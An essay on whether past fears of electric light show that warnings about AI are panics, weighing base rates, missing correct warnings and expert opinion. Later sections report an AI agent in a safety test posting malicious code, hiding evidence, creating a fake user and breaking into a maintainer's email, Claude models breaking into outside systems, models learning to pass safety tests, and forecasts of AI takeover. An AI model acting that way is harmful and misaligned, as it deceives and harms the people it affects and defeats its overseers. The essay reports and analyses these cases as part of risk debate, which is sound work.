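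Edison was a bootlegger in this sense in 1889, since the safety rules he asked for would have crippled Westinghouse. But he lost. New York put the wires underground, which he had opposed, and AC companies kept growing. One case cannot refute a theory about what usually happens, and Andreessen may be right about banks. Still, with electric light, the first technology on his list, the public got a useful safety rule without the self-interested campaigner getting the rules he wanted. To show that a rule for AI would do more harm than good, Andreessen would have to estimate that rule's harms and benefits, which he cannot do by counting past panics.

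### Whether electric light caused a panic

By Andreessen's definition, a panic requires people to believe that the technology will destroy the world or society. Few people seem to have believed this about electric light. In *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, 2026), Ben Landau-Taylor, who is sceptical that AI is about to destroy humanity, looked for popular predictions of technological doom and found none from the decades when trains and electric lights entered city life. The closest was the "coal question", the worry that industrial civilisation would end when the coal ran out, but that worry stayed among intellectuals. Others have searched for forecasts that electricity would end the world and also found none. These searches do not prove that no such forecast exists, but Guo and Andreessen need only one example, and neither provides it.

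One story connects electric light with the end of the world. Feifer repeats a report that an elderly man on the edge of Wabash saw the courthouse lamps in the distance and ran indoors shouting, "Down on your knees, Mary. The end of the world is here." If it happened, the man mistook a strange glow in the sky for Judgement Day and was not predicting what electric lighting would do.

*Frankenstein* is another supposed example. Willison (2024) quotes the investor James Cham, who said that the novel drew on people's concern about electricity but helped nobody make better policy, and who worried that many critics of AI were doing the same. Feifer asked a historian of medicine whether the novel expressed a panic about electricity, and the historian rejected the idea. In 1818 electricity affected too few people to cause a panic. People were more afraid of grave robbers, who supplied the new medical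 schools with bodies.

On a looser definition, a moral panic is any surge of public alarm out of proportion to the threat, even if nobody expects the end of the world. The most awkward evidence for the optimists here comes from the Archive's own podcast. Feifer began his electricity episode expecting to ask, as he usually does, why people had feared the new thing. Adam Allerhand, a retired chemist who wrote a history of electric lighting, told him that this case was different. Feifer came to agree that electricity "wasn't something people actively resisted", and spent the episode asking why not.

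The answer Feifer liked best came from the historian Jill Jonnes. Electricity at first did jobs that people already knew. It gave light, which gas had done less safely, and it turned machinery, which horses in Manhattan had often done by walking in circles for hours. People were also used to electricity by the time they had it at home, because they had encountered it in hotels and offices years earlier. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on interviews about American cities, and Feifer does not test it against other inventions.

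He may also understate the unease. He calls the Wabash lamps "super controversial", and the lighting historian Jane Brox told him that every new phase of lighting on record had caused some anxiety. The complaints about eyes, complexions and glare fit that description, but they amount to scattered anxiety and dislike, and a great many people were buying lamps at the same time.

The campaign against AC is the other possible example of a panic, since Edison and Harold Brown tried hard to start one. Feifer thinks they failed completely. People kept buying AC systems, and Edison's own company began developing one soon after a merger in 1889. But some people credit the campaign with keeping AC out of homes for more than fifty years, and point out that some American households still had DC in the 1950s.

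Feifer has the better case. Old DC supplies survived because utilities had already paid for the cables and customers owned motors that ran on DC. A lasting fear of AC would have hurt its sales, but customers kept buying it even though the campaign persuaded officials that it was a good way to kill a prisoner.

### Whether the fear was mistaken

Alarm surged in New York in the autumn of 1889. After the lineman John Feeks died, building owners cut down the wires attached to their walls, and a Tribune columnist wanted to go back to gaslight. The city eventually removed more than a million feet of wire. Of all the episodes in the history of electric light, this one has the strongest claim to be called a panic, but the danger was real, as the lighting companies' own lawyers had admitted.

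A real danger can still cause too much alarm. Feifer cites reports that electric current killed 17 New Yorkers between May 1887 and September 1889. That is about seven a year in a city of 1.5 million people, or roughly one in 200,000. Westinghouse liked to compare electricity with street cars and gas, which killed about one in 17,000. On these figures, an optimist can fairly say that the newspapers worried about the wrong danger.

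But the deaths were bunching together. Brown's list for that autumn has six in five weeks, and if that pace had lasted a year it would have come to

6 × 52 ÷ 5 ≈ 62 deaths,

or one New Yorker in 24,000, which is close to the rate for street cars and gas. Five bad weeks are a poor basis for a yearly rate, and most of the dead worked on the wires. All the same, New Yorkers could not know whether the pace would continue, the law had required burial since 1884, and everyone knew what the remedy was. Demanding it was reasonable, even if some of the newspaper prose was overheated.

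The mistaken fears concerned optic nerves, sleepless chickens and giant corn. None of them emptied a street or changed a law, and the last two may well have been jokes. The public was largely right about the dangers that seriously alarmed it, and there is little sign that the mistaken fears caused public alarm, so the argument's first two premises are true of different fears. To support the conclusion about AI, the argument needs a single episode that was both a panic and a mistake, and electric light does not provide a clear one.

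New Yorkers stopped worrying about overhead wires because the city took them down. That doesn't fit accounts in which every panic ends the same way. An article on the Genetic Literacy Project site, for example, describes a "Tech Panic Cycle" whose last stage is "Moving On", when old fears are exposed and ridiculed.

Optimists about AI have better examples of failed predictions of doom than the fears of electric light. Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, uses the twentieth century's fears of war, including the British warning that European civilisation would be "wiped out" in the next one. Prominent people made these predictions, many others believed them, and civilisation survived. Palladium dates the first popular belief of this kind to the years just after the First World War, and follows it through nuclear winter and overpopulation.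 But the forecasters of war were partly right, because the next war did come, and bombers burned London, Dresden and Tokyo.

### What a clipping can prove

Ng and Andreessen treat the Archive's collection as evidence that people panicked. An old newspaper item is good evidence of what was printed on a certain day, but much weaker evidence of what the public believed.

The Pessimists Archive newsletter reproduced, under the heading "Crazy Ideas", a 1903 news item about a man "possessed of the idea" that electricity had shrunk his head and rotted his bones. Anslow likens this to conspiracy theories about 5G phone networks. But the reporter's wording presents the belief as a delusion, and the item was news because the belief was odd. Like the story of the Devon family who thought their neighbours were poisoning them with electric light, it shows that somebody was frightened and that the newspaper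 did not expect its readers to share the fear.

Even a thousand such clippings would not show how common a fear was if somebody had chosen them for being alarming. A historian would need to know what the same papers printed in praise of electric light, or what share of all the coverage was hostile. The letters to *The Times* in 1878, mostly about cost and practicality, are more useful than any single scare because they include people who were not worried. Actions are better evidence still, because people who were widely afraid of electric light indoors would have refused it. Edison's first station grew from 59 customers in 1882 to 513 by the end of 1883.

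The second gap is the lack of warnings that came true. The writer Alan Jacobs, in marginal notes on Andreessen's essay, asked whether anyone had ever correctly predicted a bad outcome from a technology and, if so, where those people were in the Archive. The argument depends on a base rate, the share of such alarms that turned out to be false. A collection of 100 false alarms and no correct ones can't establish that rate. If there were also 10 correct alarms in the world, 91 per cent of the total were false, but if there were 300, only 25 per cent were. Anslow calls his project an archive of technophobia and moral panics, so he has no duty to collect sound warnings, but people who use it to estimate how often alarm is justified need them.

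### What the optimists can still say

An optimist can give up the word "panic" and still make the more modest point that alarm tends to run ahead of the evidence. A newspaper could print the oculists' claim about the optic nerve in 1885, but Verhoeff and Bell did not publish their experiments until 1916. For thirty years householders faced a frightening medical claim that nobody had properly tested. Somebody who dismissed it because people had always complained about new lamps would have been right.

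This has some modern support. Boran cites George Gaskell of the London School of Economics, who found in 1999 that public fear of a technology followed the volume of media coverage rather than the size of the risk. If that holds generally, the level of alarm about AI is a poor guide to the danger, and the milder episodes illustrate this as well as the dramatic ones do.

This is a fair reply and a good reason to ask what evidence supports a warning, but it is no reason to dismiss a warning that has evidence. A householder who ignored the oculists would have made a bad mistake by also ignoring the danger of overhead wires, and could have told the two apart by looking at who had died and how. Reassurances sometimes went beyond the evidence too, as when fire insurers approved wire whose insulation failed in the rain.

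## Whether the comparison with AI holds

Even if electric light had caused a panic and the panic had been a mistake, optimists would still need to show that this makes alarm about AI less likely to be right.

### What a list of false alarms can prove

The optimists' best argument draws on many past technologies. People have feared trains, cars, radio, computers and genetically modified crops, and none of these ended civilisation. If the reference class (the past cases chosen for comparison) is feared technologies, the base rate of civilisation-ending disasters is zero.

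Zero disasters in a limited number of cases do not mean zero risk. A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a rough estimate for the next case by adding one to the number of disasters and two to the number of cases. With an invented total of fifty feared technologies, the estimate is

(0 + 1) ÷ (50 + 2) ≈ 2 per cent.

Laplace's rule starts from the assumption that disaster is as likely as not, so 2 per cent is probably too high for an ordinary invention. Anyone who accepts a figure that low should want strong evidence before believing that AI will probably end civilisation.

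People who cite only one or two old fears have a much weaker argument, because a mistaken fear proves only that fears can be mistaken, which everybody already knew. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares this to reasoning that AI must be a fish because somebody once wrongly denied that halibut are fish. He calls it the "coffeepocalypse" argument, after a thread that used old fears of coffee to dismiss fears of AI.

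He then looks for a better version of the argument. The coffee story might be meant to remind people of many other false alarms, but people also took tobacco, leaded petrol and the painkiller OxyContin too lightly. An optimist who relies on the rule that people worry too much would have to show that false alarms are more common than neglected dangers, and Alexander doubts that anyone has. Or the story might be one small piece of evidence among many, in which case it matters how somebody found it. A fear picked at random from history would tell us a little, but anyone who looks for a false alarm will always find one.

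Alexander applies the same standard to an argument from his own side. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who warns about AI, points out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how one could happen. Alexander used to like this argument, but he now finds it hard to say why it is any better than the coffee example.

How much a new alarm should worry anyone depends on how often people raise alarms about harmless technologies and how often they raise them about dangerous ones. In an example with invented numbers, 20 of 1,000 technologies are dangerous.

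Suppose first that people are easily frightened, and that alarm greets 90 per cent of harmless technologies and 95 per cent of dangerous ones. That makes 882 false alarms and 19 correct ones, so the chance that a technology is dangerous, given that people are alarmed about it, is

19 ÷ (19 + 882) ≈ 2.1 per cent.

Now suppose that people are hard to frighten, and that alarm greets only 5 per cent of harmless technologies and 50 per cent of dangerous ones. There are 49 false alarms and 10 correct ones, and the chance is

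10 ÷ (10 + 49) ≈ 17 per cent.

If people panic over nearly everything, their panic over AI is almost no evidence of whether AI is dangerous, and it gives no reason to think AI is safer than it seemed before. The estimated chance that AI is dangerous would fall below 2 per cent only if harmless technologies caused alarm more often than dangerous ones, and a collection of old fears cannot show that. Even when people are hard to frighten, 49 of the 59 alarms are false. Someone could therefore collect many false alarms in that case too, although an alarm would make danger more than eight times as likely.

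### Cases missing from the list

Alan Jacobs, in his notes on Andreessen's essay, asked about the people who had correctly predicted harm. One was Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, who reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was injuring workers. Britain did not ban asbestos completely until 1999. Another was Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, who predicted in 1925 that leaded petrol would poison people so gradually that nearly everyone would be using it before the government recognized the danger. The United States banned leaded petrol for cars in 1996.

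Optimists can reply that neither asbestos nor lead threatened civilisation. That reply defends the claim that feared technologies don't end the world, but not the broader claim that alarm about technology is usually mistaken. The warnings about asbestos and lead were sound, but two cases are too few to show how often such warnings are correct.

*The Doomers Were Right*, an essay from October 2025, argues that many old warnings came true by the standards of the people who gave them. People who said that a novelty would change their society's values were often correct, and their descendants see no loss because they hold the new values. Even the fear of coffee fits this argument, since kings and queens thought coffee houses would breed revolution, and Alexander notes that people did organise in them before the Glorious Revolution and the French Revolution.

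People can correctly predict a change and still be wrong that it will be harmful. Most people today, for example, would not want the old kings back. But this argument depends on later generations being alive to prefer the result, so it does not apply to a warning of extinction.

Extinction is also missing from the list simply because nobody could have survived to record it. If many civilisations each develop fifty risky technologies, and each technology has a 0.1 per cent chance of ending its civilisation, about 95 per cent of the civilisations survive all fifty. If the chance is 5 per cent, only about 8 per cent survive. Historians in every surviving civilisation would find no fatal disasters in their records, whether the risk per technology had been 0.1 or 5 per cent.

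The optimists' best answer is to look at near misses. If ordinary inventions carried a 5 per cent chance of ending civilisation, the survivors would probably also remember inventions that had killed a tenth or half of humanity. There have been alarming close calls with nuclear weapons, but none with lamps or trains. The good record is therefore evidence that ordinary inventions are unlikely to end civilisation, but it is much weaker evidence about AI if AI is more like nuclear weapons than lamps.

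### When alarm makes a technology safer

New Yorkers feared the overhead wires, and the city took them down, so they could no longer fall on anyone. Someone who recorded only the fear and the later safety would mistake this for a false alarm. A reader of Astral Codex Ten sees the same mistake in how people remember the ozone layer and the Y2K bug, which left many computers unable to handle dates after 1999. Governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that destroy ozone, and programmers spent years correcting dates, but some people now cite both as disasters that experts wrongly predicted.

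Not every safe outcome is due to the people who worried. Another reader had expected serious damage from Y2K because about half of small businesses had done nothing to prepare, and was surprised when so little went wrong. Perhaps software suppliers had fixed the problem for them, or the danger was smaller than it seemed. Crediting the alarm requires showing what people did in response and how that removed the danger, which is easy for the wires and harder for Y2K.

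The base rate therefore describes technologies that people worried about and often made safer as a result, which makes it a poor reason to stop worrying. Alarm is already affecting AI. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents. If AI turns out well, such decisions may be part of the reason, and someone compiling past fears about technology could easily leave them out.

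### Recovery and goals

The electrical accidents of the 1880s usually killed one person at a time, and other people could then find and fix the fault. New York took five years to enforce its law on burying wires, and people died because of the delay, but the city could still correct its mistake. Learning from accidents worked tolerably for electricity, but it would fail for an existential catastrophe because nobody would be able to correct the mistake afterwards.

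Even the 2.1 per cent chance in the invented example would be an enormous risk to take with everyone's life. No regulator would license a dam with that chance of drowning everyone below it. Alexander warns that multiplying a tiny probability by a vast loss can justify almost anything, and that nobody has a good theory of where such reasoning should stop, but 2 per cent is too large for that warning to apply.

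A lamp also pursues no goals. In an essay for his investment firm, a16z, Andreessen insists that AI has none either and will no more come alive than a toaster will. He may be right that a computer program wants nothing in the way an animal does, but how the program responds to obstacles matters more for safety.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the standard method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, described one case in November 2026 at the Hinton Lectures, a public series in Toronto. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that when the person who maintained the code got in the way, the agent hid the evidence and created a fake user to argue on its behalf. It also broke into the maintainer's email.

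Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases, in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, and a configuration error had connected them to the internet, so the incidents are weaker evidence of bad intent than they first appear. They also seem rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious, although it relied partly on Claude for the search.

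This evidence shows a kind of danger that electricity never posed, though it doesn't show that AI will try to take over. An AI agent can try a different route when someone blocks the first, and can deceive the person blocking it. An electrician who repaired the insulation on a wire didn't have to worry that the current would try to get around the repair.

### Who is warning

In 2023 many AI researchers signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) points out that the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, the three most cited living scientists in the field. Few old scares had such support from leading scientists. In 2008, when a man sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider because he feared it would create a black hole, physicists answered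 that cosmic rays had been hitting the Earth at higher energies for billions of years without creating one. AI researchers have no comparable argument that everything will be fine.

However, the experts' numbers are rough personal judgements rather than measurements. Hinton, for example, has called a 10 per cent chance of extinction within twenty years reasonable, but has also said he thinks the existential risk is above 50 per cent.

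Insiders can also have interests, as Edison did when he campaigned against his rival's current. Andreessen suspects AI researchers of a subtler motive, and quotes the mathematician John von Neumann's remark about Robert Oppenheimer that "some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin". A company that calls its product dangerous also implies that the product is powerful. One reader of Astral Codex Ten defended a rule of thumb that most threats "drummed up by people who stand to gain" never happen. The rule is sensible for salesmen but fits Hinton poorly, since he left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks. Another reader thought that high-status people who understand little of an issue often raise moral panics, but that this could not explain the warnings from Hinton, Russell or Bengio.

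Edison told the public that his own product was safe, whereas several people inside the AI companies express both hope and fear about theirs. The Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025), in *Import AI 431*, calls himself a "true technology optimist" but compares the newest models to a pile of clothes on a chair that begins to move in the dark. His colleague Evan Hubinger writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current models are "pretty well aligned", meaning that they mostly behave as people intend, but that he remains very worried about future ones.

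Motives are a reason to check a claim rather than to reject it. Edison was right about the danger of AC and wrong about burying the wires. Knowing that he wanted to ruin Westinghouse would not have helped anyone tell which of his claims was true.

### The evidence in late 2026

Andreessen demands better evidence from people who warn about AI. He asks, "What is the testable hypothesis?" and how anyone would know they were getting into a danger zone. Cotra partly supports him. She calls the science of losing control of AI "nascent" and says there is no settled way to measure whether a system might try to undermine human control. But she also finds the companies' reassurances poorly supported, because a model that does well on safety tests may simply have learned in training how to pass them. Without good tests, both the warnings and the reassurances remain uncertain.

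Christiano's forecast does at least have a time frame, since he said at the Hinton Lectures that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He meant that AI systems would "call the shots" on Earth and that a person trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one trying to stop the American military. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues at full speed. A week later he told an interviewer that the risk over the next year looked more like 10 per cent than 1 per cent. He had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) makes clear that he was speaking for himself.

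Three years without an AI takeover would count against Christiano's 50 per cent estimate but would not refute it. If development continues at full speed and no takeover has happened by November 2029, somebody who began by giving equal weight to his estimate and to a sceptic's 1 per cent should favour the sceptic by 99 to 50, or about two to one. Andreessen can fairly ask for forecasts that people could check sooner and less dangerously.

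Outside reviewers have begun to examine the companies' own claims. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against their developers' intentions was low. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this claim in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought Anthropic was probably right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. They gave much less credit to its safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was short and relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have blocked the review's publication, but removed nothing.

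An optimist can point out that the people best placed to find a present catastrophe did not find one. But their reason for thinking the risk is low weakens as models improve, just as insulation that was good enough for household current could be deadly at 2,000 volts. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But it also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

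The slow spread of electricity gives the optimists a better comparison than the panics do, but it concerns how quickly such models could change the world, which is a separate question. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor count electricity as a "normal" technology even though it transformed society. American factories took about forty years after Edison opened his first power station to get most of their power from electric motors, partly because owners had to rebuild the factories to gain much from the change. If AI spreads as slowly, its harms will probably appear gradually and people will have time to respond.

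Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, defend a version of this view that takes recent progress seriously. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit its effects. A new drug still has to go through years of clinical trials. They also see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose answers are easy to check and open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. But Christiano was alarmed by the hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month. These results are compatible, because a proof is much easier to check than a research programme.

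The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether AI will soon do open-ended work well, and whether its effects would then depend on how quickly people adopt it. A hospital or a factory can take years to adopt a new tool. But an AI agent can break into a computer system whether or not the system's owner has adopted AI, so slow institutions offer less protection against the danger Christiano has in mind than against mass unemployment. Kapoor and colleagues do not rely on slow adoption alone. They also want society to become more resilient, which they call the most neglected defence.

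Gradual harm is not always easy to reverse, either. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, speaking to radiologists in 2025, said that people had judged early cars as a new type of horse and worried that they would frighten real ones. According to the RSNA Daily Bulletin, she argued that they should have been discussing pollution, demand for fossil fuels and suburbs. These effects came only with large numbers of cars, and by then whole cities depended on driving.

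### The cost of delay

Andreessen calls developing AI "a moral obligation", because he expects it to cure diseases and make nearly everything better. If he is right, delay will leave people to die of diseases that AI could have cured. Kapoor and colleagues, who are far more cautious, also criticise resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. False alarms do other harm too. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who criticises companies' claims about today's AI, worries that dramatic predictions distract people from cybercrime and misinformation. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he also fears a "boy-who-cried wolf" effect, in which nobody listens when a more dangerous system arrives.

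A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how the costs compare. Suppose that delaying AI by a year would cost 8 million lives that it could have saved, and that extinction would kill all 8 billion people alive. The delay would break even if it lowered the chance of extinction by

8 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.1 percentage points.

This seems to clearly favor caution if the delay makes AI safer. Waiting a year and learning nothing would sacrifice 8 million lives for no benefit, and if careful developers stopped while reckless ones carried on, the risk could rise. Christiano wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, which he thinks would take at least some months and possibly a year. Otherwise, he argues, a rival could steal the methods and get ahead just when the careful companies had slowed down. According to Constantin, Christiano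 admits that few people share his view.
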